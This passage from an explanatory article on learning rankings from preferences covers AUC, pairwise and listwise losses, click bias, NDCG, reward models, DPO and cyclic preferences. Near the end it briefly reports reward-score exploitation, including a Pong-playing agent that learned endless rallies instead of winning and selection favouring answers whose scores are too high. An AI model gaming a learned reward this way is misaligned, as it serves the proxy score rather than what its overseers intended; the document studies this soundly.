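Another measure is how often a set of one instance from each grade is in the right order. Fürnkranz and colleagues object that it is too sensitive to small mistakes. If two grades contain one wine each and the program swaps those two wines, the measure is 0 even when every other pair is right. It has the advantage of judging the order as a whole, whereas the areas for separate pairs of grades can conflict. For example, suppose the grade 1 wines score 3, 5 and 7, the grade 2 wines 1, 6 and 8, and the grade 3 wines 2, 4 and 9. The grade 2 wine outscores the grade 1 wine in five of nine pairs, and the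 grade 3 wine outscores the grade 2 wine in five of nine, but the grade 3 wine outscores the grade 1 wine in only four.

### Training on pairs

Since the area counts pairs, an obvious way to raise it is to train on pairs. For a good instance x and a bad instance x′, let d = f(x) − f(x′). The pair is in the right order when d is positive. The number of wrong pairs changes in sudden jumps as f changes, which makes it hard to minimise directly, so pairwise methods minimise a more convenient function of d:

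- the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − d), in the ranking support vector machine, which classifies differences between feature lists
- the *exponential loss*, e^−d, in RankBoost, which builds f as a weighted sum of many simple rules
- the *logistic loss*, ln(1 + e^−d), which treats each pair as a Bradley–Terry comparison that the good instance won.

The drawback of training on pairs of instances is that there can be too many of them. Ten thousand good and ten thousand bad instances make 100 million pairs. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that a single ranking support vector machine could take hours or days to train.

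Some methods avoid listing the pairs. *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (2026) computes the area from a sum of ranks. If the ten wines are numbered from 1 at the bottom to 10 at the top, the good wines in the first order above have ranks 10, 9, 8, 7 and 5, which add up to 39. The lowest possible sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and the difference, 24, is the number of correctly ordered pairs. Sorting n instances takes time proportional to n log n, while comparing them in pairs takes time proportional to n². Ranks change in jumps, so the method replaces them with a smooth approximation during training.

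### Sorting by estimated probability

A simpler approach is to ignore the pairs, estimate the probability η(x) that each instance x is good, and sort by that estimate. If the estimates are correct, no other order has a higher expected area under the ROC curve. Take two wines with probabilities η and η′. The first is good and the second bad with probability η(1 − η′), and the reverse holds with probability η′(1 − η). Subtracting the second probability from the first gives η − η′, so the wine more likely to be good should be ranked higher.

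Kotłowski, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier (2011), in *Bipartite Ranking through Minimization of Univariate Loss*, asked how much ranking quality this approach loses. The answer depends on the loss function. Minimising classification errors only requires f to have the correct sign, so a wine with a 55% chance of being good may get the same score as one with a 95% chance. Logistic regression instead minimises ln(1 + e^−yf(x)), where y is 1 for a good instance and −1 for a bad one. The expected loss is lowest when f(x) = ln(η/(1 − η)), the log odds that x is good. This rises with η, so sorting by f is the same as sorting by η. Exponential loss gives half this value, and therefore the same order.

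Real estimates contain errors. The *regret* of f is the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible. Kotłowski and colleagues proved that

shortfall in area ≤ 2√(logistic regret).

If the logistic regret is 0.0001, for example, the area is within 0.02 of the best possible. Their result uses a balanced loss, which gives the two grades equal total weight. They argue that the balancing matters little in practice, because changing the weights adds the same constant to every ideal score and leaves the order unchanged.

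Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, removed the balancing and extended the result to many other losses. The proof has two steps. If p is the share of good instances, the shortfall in area is at most 1/(p(1 − p)) times the average error in the estimated probabilities. For a class of losses that Agarwal calls *strongly proper*, the regret is also at least a fixed multiple of the average squared error. For the logistic loss, these steps give

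shortfall in area ≤ √(logistic regret) / (√2 × p(1 − p)).

The guarantee is weak when one grade is rare. With a regret of 0.0001, the limit is 0.028 if half the instances are good, but 0.71 if only 1% are. The second limit is looser than the one for a random order, which falls short by at most 0.5 on average.

Both results also compare f with the best of all possible functions. If the program can only fit linear functions and the true probabilities follow a complicated pattern, the regret stays large however much data the program has. The linear function with the lowest logistic loss may then have a smaller area than the best linear function trained on pairs.

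Kotłowski and colleagues tested linear models on artificial data, including data from nonlinear rules, and found differences of at most about 0.01 between pairwise and ordinary training. On 11 real datasets, they found no consistent advantage for any method, although the pairwise support vector machine had the highest area under the ROC curve on seven, usually by a small margin. The main exception was the small Haberman dataset, where it scored 0.68 and logistic regression 0.62.

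Training on pairs does not guarantee the best order. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (2012) proves that minimising the pairwise exponential or logistic loss leads to the best possible area under the ROC curve (AUC) as the regret goes to zero, but its general argument does not extend to the hinge loss.

### Pairwise training of deep networks

More recent experiments suggest that the choice of pairwise loss matters more than the choice between pairs and single instances. In *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained deep networks on image and text tasks with two grades. Their baseline was cross-entropy, which is the logistic loss on single instances. Training on pairs with the plain hinge loss gave a lower AUC than cross-entropy on ten of the 12 tasks they list for an image network and a small language model. In one task, telling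 contradictory sentences from neutral ones, the AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance, compared with 0.72 for cross-entropy.

The *squared hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − d)², did much better. It beat cross-entropy on six of the 12 tasks when the researchers used it from the start, and on nine when they trained with cross-entropy first and then switched. The largest gain was 0.033, but results on that task varied by more than that between runs.

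Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly each loss pushes the scores in a pair apart. Both losses ignore pairs whose scores are already at least 1 apart in the right order. For all other pairs, the hinge loss pushes equally hard, whether the scores are tied or the bad instance is 3 points ahead. The squared hinge loss pushes four times as hard in the second case as in the first. Starting with cross-entropy helps because it reduces the number of badly misordered pairs. If a good instance scores far below a bad one, at least one of the scores must be far from where it should be, and cross-entropy penalises that heavily.

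### Decompositions for many grades

Estimating one probability is not enough when there are more than two grades. Fürnkranz and colleagues compared two ways of splitting the task into several two-grade problems.

One way to score instances comes from a method for ordinal classification by Eibe Frank and Mark Hall. For m grades, it trains m − 1 models, each estimating the probability that an instance is above a certain grade. The score is the sum of these probabilities. If a wine has a 95% chance of being above grade 1, 80% of being above grade 2, 50% of being above grade 3 and 10% of being above grade 4, its score is 2.35. The score is always the expected grade minus 1, so this wine's expected grade is 3.35.

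The other trains a model for each pair of grades, using only the instances with those grades, and adds up the probabilities in favour of the higher grade. Each model has an easier problem, but it must also score instances that belong to neither of its grades. For example, a model trained only on wines of grades 2 and 3 still contributes to the score of a wine of grade 5.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested both decompositions on 25 datasets, using logistic regression for the separate models, and also tested a linear ranking support vector machine. They ranked the four methods on each dataset by C-index, with 1 as the best rank. Frank and Hall's method had the best average rank, 1.68, compared with 2.64 for the support vector machine and 2.72 and 2.96 for two versions of the decomposition into pairs of grades. The difference was statistically significant. But when the task was to name the grade,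 the decomposition into pairs was more accurate on 15 datasets and less accurate on nine. They attribute its weaker ranking to models scoring instances from grades they were not trained on.

In 21 of the datasets, the researchers made the grades by dividing a numerical outcome, such as a house price, into five ranges. Only four datasets had real grades, and the support vector machine did best on three of those, by less than 0.005 each time. The evidence for Frank and Hall's method is therefore weaker for human judgements than the averages suggest.

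With more than two grades, there may also be no best order. According to *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (2015), a scoring function is optimal if it is optimal for every two-grade subproblem. Suppose wine X gets grades 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and wine Y gets them with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. To separate grade 2 from grade 1, Y should come first, because its odds of a 2 rather than a 1 are 3 to 1 and X's are 1 to 2. To separate grade 3 from grade 2, X should come first, because its odds of a 3 rather than a 2 are 2 to 1 and Y's are 1 to 3.

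Frank and Hall's score gives X and Y the same value because both have an expected grade of 2, but this tie depends on how the grades are numbered. If the top grade were 4 instead of 3, X would score higher, by 2.4 to 2.2. If the bottom grade were 0 instead of 1, Y would score higher, by 1.8 to 1.6. Neither change affects the order of the grades. *Ranking Data with Continuous Labels through Oriented Recursive Partitions* (2018) avoids this problem by defining an optimal ranking as one whose order is right for every cut-off between high and low outcomes, since renumbering leaves the cut-offs unchanged. No order of X and Y meets this requirement. Choosing between them is like choosing between two lotteries, and requires knowing how much better each grade is than the one below.

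### What a grade expresses

Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe star ratings as an ordinal utility scale, so the steps between ratings need not be equal. Two wines with the same rating may also differ in quality.

A score learned from grades may not measure how good an item is, even when differences between scores have a definite meaning. In bipartite ranking with logistic regression, for example, a wine's score is the logarithm of the odds that it is graded good. If 99% of tasters find one wine just good enough to pass, and 80% find another superb while the rest dislike it, the first wine gets the higher score.

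Some datasets give each item more than one kind of label. A search company, for example, may know both whether users clicked a page and whether a judge found it relevant. In an experiment in *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025), training on clicks alone gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.74 for clicks and 0.61 for relevance, while training on relevance alone gave 0.70 and 0.67. Combining the two labels into one before training gave 0.73 and 0.68, so little was lost in this case. However, the rule for combining the labels still determines which pages rank first when clicks and relevance disagree.

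Pooling grades from several people assumes that they use the scale in the same way. Suppose a generous taster gives two mediocre wines four and five stars, and a strict taster gives two excellent wines two and three. Each has ordered their own wines correctly, but all four comparisons between the two tasters' wines are wrong. If ten tasters each grade a tenth of the wines, about 90% of all pairs depend on this assumption, because different people graded the two wines.

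Pairwise training can avoid the assumption by using only pairs from the same taster, but this discards those 90%. The regret bounds do not account for this advantage, because they assume the grades are correct. A program that estimates probabilities can instead fit a separate leniency for each taster, but this corrects only for overall generosity. It does not help if one taster uses the whole scale and another gives nearly every wine a three or a four.

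## Object ranking

In object ranking, a program learns from comparisons between objects and then orders objects that nobody has compared. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier define the task by a possibly infinite reference set of objects and a finite number of comparisons of the form "x is preferred to y". The learned rule ranks any finite selection from the set.

### Learning a score from differences

Suppose a merchant describes each wine by its body and fruitiness and uses the linear score f = a × body + b × fruit. A taster prefers wine X, with features (4, 7), to wine Y, with features (6, 6). The score agrees with the taster if 4a + 7b > 6a + 6b, or −2a + b > 0. The comparison can therefore be treated as a classification example, in which the difference X − Y = (−2, 1) is labelled positive and its negation (2, −1) is labelled negative. Any method for training a linear classifier can then estimate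 a and b.

Suppose the taster also prefers a wine with features (8, 5) to one with features (3, 6). The difference is (5, −1), so 5a − b > 0. Together, the two comparisons imply that a point of fruit is worth between two and five points of body. They do not determine the order of every pair of wines. With a = 1 and b = 2.5, a wine with features (5, 7) scores 22.5 and one with features (2, 8) scores 22, but with b = 4 they score 33 and 34.

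The ranking support vector machine chooses the weights with the smallest a² + b² for which every preferred wine scores at least 1 higher than the wine it was preferred to. Here they are a = 2/3 and b = 7/3, so a point of fruit counts as much as 3.5 points of body, and the (2, 8) wine beats the (5, 7) wine by 1/3. The figure of 3.5 comes from requiring the same minimum lead in both comparisons, not from the taster. If the comparisons conflict, the method allows some shortfalls and adds a hinge loss for each to the quantity it minimizes. Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist, used it in 2002 to order search results.

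If wines X and Y differ by (−2, 1), a linear score must order every other pair with that difference the same way, however fruity both wines are. A neural network can avoid this restriction. In Tesauro's paired network, the two halves share weights, so each comparison trains a single scoring function, raising the preferred item's score relative to the other's.

The pairing also guarantees consistency. A network that takes both feature lists as one long input may rank x above y when x comes first and y above x when y comes first. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe a partial fix, which runs such a network h in both orders and uses h(x, y) − h(y, x). Swapping x and y then always reverses the score's sign, but the rankings can still form cycles, unlike those from Tesauro's design. Microsoft researchers built a similar network, RankNet, in 2005, and the Bing search engine used it when it launched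 in 2009.

### Pairs or whole lists

A program can learn from a ranking of several objects by splitting it into pairs or by using the whole list. Splitting gives long lists much more influence than short ones unless the program adjusts the weights. A ranking of 10 objects contains 45 pairs and a ranking of 100 contains 4,950, so without adjustment the longer ranking counts as much as 110 of the shorter ones.

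Splitting a ranking into pairs also ignores that the pairs came from a single order. Suppose A, B and C have Bradley–Terry weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the three comparisons were independent, the order A, B, C would have a probability of 3/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.30, and the probabilities of the six possible rankings would total 0.80. The remaining 0.20 would fall on the two cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain.

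*Listwise* training uses the probability of the whole ranking, often from the Plackett–Luce model. In the example, this model gives the ranking A, B, C a probability of 1/3, and the probabilities of all six possible rankings add up to 1. As in label ranking, the weights can depend on features, and the program can fit them to lists of different lengths containing different objects. However, much of the available data does not come as lists.

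### Clicks as comparisons

Search engines collect vast numbers of clicks. A common rule for turning clicks into comparisons compares each clicked page only with the unclicked pages above it, because people tend to read from the top and may not have seen the ones below. As a result, every recorded comparison favours a lower page over a higher one. Reversing the list would satisfy them all, so training needs a further constraint to rule out that solution.

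Click counts are a biased measure of preference because people click on high results partly for their position. They either look no further or trust the search engine's ranking. A program that ignores this *position bias* learns to reproduce the existing order.

Suppose 100 people are shown search results with page A in first place and page B in fifth. Thirty click A and ten click B. If everyone looked at first place but only 20 people looked as far as fifth, half of those who saw B clicked it, compared with 30% for A. *Inverse propensity weighting* corrects for this difference in exposure by dividing each click by the probability that a user looks at that position. A's clicks still count as 30, but B's count as 10/0.2 = 50.

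To estimate these probabilities, the operator can move the same page between positions at random for a small share of users and compare the click rates. If only 1% of users look at a position, each click there counts 100 times, so a few accidental clicks can distort the result. Weighting clicks also can't correct for pages that nobody saw. The simple version of the correction assumes that people who look at a page click it only on its merits, so it does not remove the effect of trust in the engine.

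### NDCG

An object ranking may contain thousands of entries, of which a user reads ten. Search engineers therefore rarely use Kendall distance, which counts every misordered pair equally. Their standard measure is *normalised discounted cumulative gain*, or NDCG. A judge grades each page for relevance, and a page with grade g in position i contributes

g / log₂(i + 1).

The divisor is 1 for first place, 1.58 for second, 2 for third and 2.32 for fourth. NDCG is the sum of these contributions divided by the largest sum any order could give, so a perfect order scores 1.

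Suppose four pages have grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The best order has a sum of 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 + 0 = 4.76. Swapping the top two pages reduces the sum to 4.39 and the NDCG to 0.92. Swapping the bottom two instead reduces the NDCG only to 0.99, although each swap has a Kendall distance of 1 from the best order.

The formula adds and divides grades, so it treats them as cardinal. A common variant replaces g with 2^g − 1, which keeps the order of the grades but widens the gaps at the top. Suppose a phone screen has room for two results, and one engine shows a page with grade 3 followed by a page with grade 0, while another shows two pages with grade 2. The second engine scores higher under the plain formula, 3.26 to 3, but the first scores higher under the variant, 7 to 4.89. As in instance ranking, the order of the grades alone is not enough to choose between the engines.

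### Dyad ranking

Basic object ranking uses one order for all circumstances, but the best web page depends on the query and the best wine depends on the meal. Adding the meal's features to a linear score does not change the ranking. If f = c × richness of the meal + d × tannin of the wine, a richer meal changes every wine's score by the same amount, so the differences between the wines' scores stay the same.

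The score needs features that combine properties of the dish and the wine. Suppose the score is f = richness × tannin − 3 × tannin, where richness describes the dish and tannin describes the wine. For a steak with a richness of 5, the score is 2 × tannin, so the most tannic wine comes first. For oysters with a richness of 1, the score is −2 × tannin, so the order reverses.

Schäfer and Hüllermeier proposed this approach in 2018 under the name *dyad ranking*, where a dyad is a context paired with an alternative. As Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe it, the program turns each dyad into one list of joint features and learns a single function to score these lists. The task is object ranking if the context never changes, and label ranking if the alternatives have names but no features. In label ranking, multiplying the meal's features by a yes-or-no entry for each wine's name gives every wine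 its own block of coefficients, as in constraint classification.

### Reward models

A reward model ranks dyads too. The context is a user's prompt x, the alternative is an answer y, and a language model turns the two into a long list of numbers. A final linear layer converts this list into the score r(x, y). For each comparison between a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training reduces the Bradley–Terry loss

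−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d).

The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case close to the calculation with two wines, in which the language model's features stay fixed and some linear score orders every training pair correctly. The weights of the final layer then converge to the direction that a ranking support vector machine would choose.

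In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which behaviour was better. A neural network scored each moment of a clip, and the sum of these scores served as the clip's utility in the Bradley–Terry formula. The program controlling the robots and playing the games learned to increase these scores while people continued to compare clips of its latest behaviour.

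Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) in 2023. It omits the separate reward model and applies the same loss to the language model. The score of an answer y to a prompt x is β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the tuned and the original model give that answer.

### How well tuned language models order answers

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models tuned on comparisons give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. Most of the models, which included Llama 2 7B Chat, Zephyr 7B DPO and others of the time, put fewer than 60% of pairs in the right order. On one dataset, four tuned models scored 53% or 54% with an adjustment for answer length and 40% to 42% without it. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities,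 and people often prefer them.

Chen and colleagues also calculated what perfect training would achieve. If a share α of people prefer one answer to another, it would multiply the original model's odds in favour of that answer by

(α/(1 − α))^(1/β).

With α = 0.75 and β = 0.1, the factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which is enough to reverse most mistakes. The median accuracy under perfect training was between 73% and 99%, depending on the model and the adjustment for length.

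In practice, a model with 2.8 billion parameters trained by DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of its wrongly ordered pairs by the time it began to overfit. This happened because DPO scores an answer relative to the original model. If the original model assigns the rejected answer 1,000 times the probability of the preferred one, a tenfold improvement in that ratio lowers the loss but still leaves the rejected answer 100 times as probable.

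A model that orders answers poorly may still write good ones. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They found that later in training, ranking accuracy kept rising while the tuned model's answers did worse in a judge model's evaluations.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, found a similar gap in newer models, which they trained on rankings of five answers. Their best method raised the share of correctly ordered pairs only from 67.9% to 70.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The share of completely correct rankings rose from 3.0% to at most 5.1%, where random guessing would get 0.8%. For a smaller model, one method raised the share of correct pairs from 48.6% to 55.4%, yet a judge preferred the tuned model's answers to the original's 81% of the time.

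Training on whole lists helped only slightly. For the 7B model, the Plackett–Luce version of DPO reached a rank correlation of 0.453, compared with 0.448 for ordinary DPO on pairs. All these tests measure agreement with another learned score, because a reward model, not people, supplied the target order.

### How well reward models order answers

Reward models only score answers, which is easier than writing them. On *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the four-answer benchmark that Thies and colleagues used to test calibration, the best model averaged 84.1%, against about 25% for guessing. It scored 98% at spotting answers that miss the point of the question, but 66% at checking precise instructions, such as not using the letter u.

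Reward models do worse when the right choice depends on what the user wants. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers to each question in different styles, then write a prompt to suit each answer. For the definition of armed robbery, one prompt asks for precise legal wording and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models ordered 70% of pairs correctly, and the highest accuracy at picking one answer from four was 49%. One small open model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 78% on RewardBench 2 but only 49% at picking the answer with the right style. It kept the same order across all three versions of a prompt in only 58% of cases when the researchers changed the wording but not the meaning.

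Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers in RMGAP, so it tests whether a reward model can follow a stated preference, not whether it predicts what real users like. Leading companies' internal reward models may perform differently.

The form of the score also matters. Razin and colleagues trained ordinary reward models and DPO-style scores to rank answers that agree with a statement higher. Both were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models remained perfect, but the DPO-style scores were right only about 2% of the time. The researchers attribute this to DPO-style training rewarding particular words, which can even lower the score of a different sentence with the same meaning. On new subjects, however, DPO-style scores did about as well as ordinary reward models or better.

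More accurate ordering does not always make a reward model more useful. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers, and the quality of the picks correlated strongly with the benchmark score (r = 0.87). But in reinforcement learning, reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 50 to 68 produced about equally good language models. Results were much worse when the reward model and the language model being trained had different starting points, for example when a reward model built on Llama Instruct was used to train a Tulu model, although both descend from the same Llama base model. The earlier study *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training.

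### What a learned score leaves out

A learned score reflects the preferences of the people who made the comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that if those people disagree, even the order of average rewards may be impossible to learn without knowing who made which comparison.

The score also depends on which objects they compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single adjustable number, and raising the probability of A lowers that of B. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO correctly makes B the most probable. With 50 comparisons of A and C and five of each other pair, it makes B the least probable. More data in the same proportions would not help, because the model cannot fit all three pairs and the most common pair has the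 most influence on the fit.

The score is an extrapolation outside the range of the comparisons. The merchant's taster compared wines with a fruitiness between 5 and 7, but the linear score adds the same amount for every point above 7. That may be harmless for sorting ordinary wines, but a winemaker who tried to maximise the score would make wine that is far too fruity.

Even within the range, selecting the highest score favours objects whose scores are too high. If 64 answers are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score is on average about 2.3 standard deviations too high. This does no harm when the answers are equally good, but if the errors raise the scores of answers with a particular fault, choosing from more answers makes one with that fault more likely to be selected.

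*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) had reward models choose among up to 64 answers and measured how closely the chosen answer matched a reference text. On collections of scholarly texts and tweets, the answer one general reward model chose from 64 was a worse match than a single answer taken without selection, by 0.038 and 0.025 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. A ranking model personalised to the user improved with more answers to choose from on all nine datasets, so the general model probably did worse partly because it had learned other people's preferences.

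Collecting new comparisons during training can extend the range as behaviour changes. When Christiano and colleagues stopped doing this, a program playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. Developers of language models usually also subtract a penalty, β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), from the reward to keep the answers close to those of the original model. A larger β makes errors in the score harder to exploit but also preserves more of the original model's mistakes.

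## Cyclic and incomplete preferences

Most of the methods described so far give each alternative a single score. A short argument supports this:

1. A rational person's preferences are complete.
2. They are also transitive.
3. Complete and transitive preferences over finitely many alternatives have a utility function.
4. Therefore, one score per alternative can represent a rational person's preferences with nothing lost.

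The third step is a theorem, so the only claims open to doubt are those about completeness and transitivity. A program that learns from real people also needs their preferences to be complete and transitive, whether or not rationality requires it.

### Gaps in preferences

Some gaps in a person's preferences would close in exactly one way with more information or reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these gaps uniquely resolvable. For example, a drinker who has never tried the Biferno may have no preference between it and the Malbec until they taste it. A learning algorithm can treat such a gap as missing data. Other gaps could close in several ways, and some may never close. Someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, however long they think about it.

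An incomplete preference differs from indifference, and a small improvement to one option can reveal the difference. Suppose someone has no preference between a career in law and one in music. If they are indifferent, an extra $100 a year in law should make them prefer it. If it doesn't, their preferences are incomplete. Giving each option a single score cannot represent this, because law with the extra $100 must score higher than law without it, and music cannot equal both.

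Several utility functions together can represent incomplete preferences. For example, one function might give music 5, law 3 and better-paid law 3.1, while another gives them 3, 5 and 5.1. If the person prefers one career to another only when both functions agree, they prefer better-paid law to law but have no preference between music and either law career.

One objection to such gaps is that they can lead to a loss. The person might swap better-paid law for music and later swap music for ordinary law, without ever acting against a preference, and end up with a worse option than they started with. But they can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already given up, which does not require complete preferences.

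Experiments often conceal incomplete preferences. *Extracting preference relations from data* points out that if participants must pick one option from every pair, and see each pair once, the recorded relation is complete by construction. Such data therefore cannot show that the participants' preferences were complete.

### Sugar and Christmas ornaments

Suppose a drinker who dislikes sugar is offered 1,000 cups of coffee. The first has no sugar, the next has one grain, and so on up to 999 grains. Nobody can taste a single grain, so the drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but they clearly prefer the first.

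Scores can still describe the preferences in this example if we add a threshold. Suppose a cup with n grains has utility −n, and the drinker prefers one cup to another when its utility is more than 50 higher, and is otherwise indifferent. The drinker is then indifferent between 0 and 30 grains and between 30 and 60, but prefers 0 to 60.

An example from the philosopher George Schumm is harder to accommodate. Three boxes of Christmas ornaments each contain a red, a green and a blue ball. The illustrative numbers below show how attractive each ball is. A buyer notices a difference of 2 between balls of the same colour, but not a difference of 1.

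| | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Box 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Box 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Comparing boxes 1 and 2, the buyer notices only that box 1 has the better red ball, and prefers box 1. Likewise, the buyer prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. These strict preferences form a cycle, so no score for whole boxes fits them, with or without a threshold.

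The three totals are equal, so if the numbers measure something the buyer cares about, the buyer has arguably made a mistake by ignoring small differences that add up. But if the buyer cares only about how the balls look to them, differences they cannot see give them no reason to change their mind.

### The money pump

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the *money pump*. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to exchange a stamp for one she prefers. She enters a shop with A. The dealer offers her C for A and 10 cents, then B for C and 10 cents, then A for B and 10 cents. She accepts each time and ends up with the stamp she came with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can then repeat the same offers.

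The argument assumes that the collector can combine stamps with another good, such as money, and has preferences over the combinations. It also assumes that each exchange she prefers is still worth some payment to her, whatever trades she has already made.

The assumption about past trades is easy to doubt, since she may stop paying once she notices what is happening. She can also plan ahead. Suppose she knows that the dealer will make these three offers in order and will stop if she refuses one. If she holds B, she will pay to exchange it for A. Trading C for B would therefore leave her with A, and she prefers C to A, so she will refuse. She makes only the first exchange, paying 10 cents for C and keeping it. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has since constructed a more elaborate series of offers that exploits even a collector who plans ahead.

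Another argument for transitivity is that preferences should guide choice, and a cycle leaves no best option. This argument rules out cycles, but it doesn't require full transitivity. The coffee drinker's indifference is not transitive, yet they can still choose the cup without sugar.

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that transitivity is part of what "prefer" means, just as it is part of what "longer than" means, and that we should therefore interpret people as having transitive preferences. This defence has the same problem as redescribing the outcomes in the Allais paradox. If no behaviour could count as a cycle, we can't predict anything from the claim that preferences are transitive.

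### Tversky's gambles

Even a successful money pump would show only that cyclic preferences are costly, not that people don't have them. The classic evidence that they do is *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969). In one experiment, the psychologist Amos Tversky used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
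| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed the chance of winning as the shaded part of a disc, which made the chances of neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart, and printed the prizes as numbers. From 18 Harvard students he selected eight whose answers in a first session tended towards cycles. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Most of them usually took the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours, preferring a to b, b to c and so on, but preferred e to a. They seemed to compare the chances first and, if these were close, take the larger prize, a rule Tversky called a *lexicographic semiorder*. As with the ornaments, the cycle comes from ignoring small differences.

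The choices varied from one trial to the next, so Tversky needed a standard for what counts as a cycle. He used *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if someone chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time.

A person can violate this condition without ever having a cyclic preference. Suppose someone ranks the options A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Their preferences are transitive on any given day, but over time they choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) and *Risky decision making* give related reasons why Tversky's data did not settle the question.

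Michel Regenwetter and colleagues made this the basis of a different test. In their *mixture model*, a person draws a transitive order at random before each choice. As *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* explains, choice probabilities among up to five options fit this model exactly when every three options satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

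The person with three orders just passes the mixture test, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the limit. If each probability in the cycle were 80%, the sum would be 1.4, and no mixture of transitive orders could explain the choices. Conversely, someone who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 60%, satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but fails the mixture test, with a sum of 1.2.

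In 2011 Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. With three options, passing their test is weak support for transitivity, because two thirds of all possible combinations of probabilities pass. With five options, as in Tversky's experiment, the test is much harder to pass.

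Later evidence is mixed. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries that might be expected to produce cycles. Suppose lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7, with equal chances. All three pay $5 on average, but in independent draws A has a 5/9 chance of paying more than B, as does B of paying more than C, and C of paying more than A. Anyone who prefers the lottery that will probably pay more therefore has cyclic preferences. With lotteries based on this idea, they found that cycles could be the most common pattern of preference, even after they considered explanations that combine transitive preferences with randomness.

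The mixture model explains cyclic choices with transitive orders, but it does not justify using a single score. For the person with three orders, the best Bradley–Terry utilities for A, B and C are equal, so they predict an even split for every pair, although the true split is two to one. A learner that fits one score loses this information whether the person has a real cycle or switches between orders.

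### Cycles from pooled data

If one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in 1785.

Pooled totals do not show whether a cycle comes from disagreement between people or from cyclic preferences within individuals. To find out, a researcher needs to know who made each comparison and needs enough comparisons per person to check each one's preferences for cycles. Many datasets for training reward models combine comparisons from many people, so a cycle in them is not evidence that any one person was inconsistent.

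### Turning cycles into a ranking

Suppose 100 tasters rank three wines, A, B and C. Forty rank them ABC, 35 rank them BCA, 20 rank them CAB, and five rank them BAC. The majority preferences form a cycle, with 60 tasters preferring A to B, 80 preferring B to C, and 55 preferring C to A.

One solution is to choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. Of the 300 comparisons, the ranking A, B, C contradicts 40 + 20 + 55 = 115. The next best, B, C, A, contradicts 125. The chosen ranking minimises the total Kendall distance to the tasters' rankings, and finding it is the same NP-hard problem as in label ranking.

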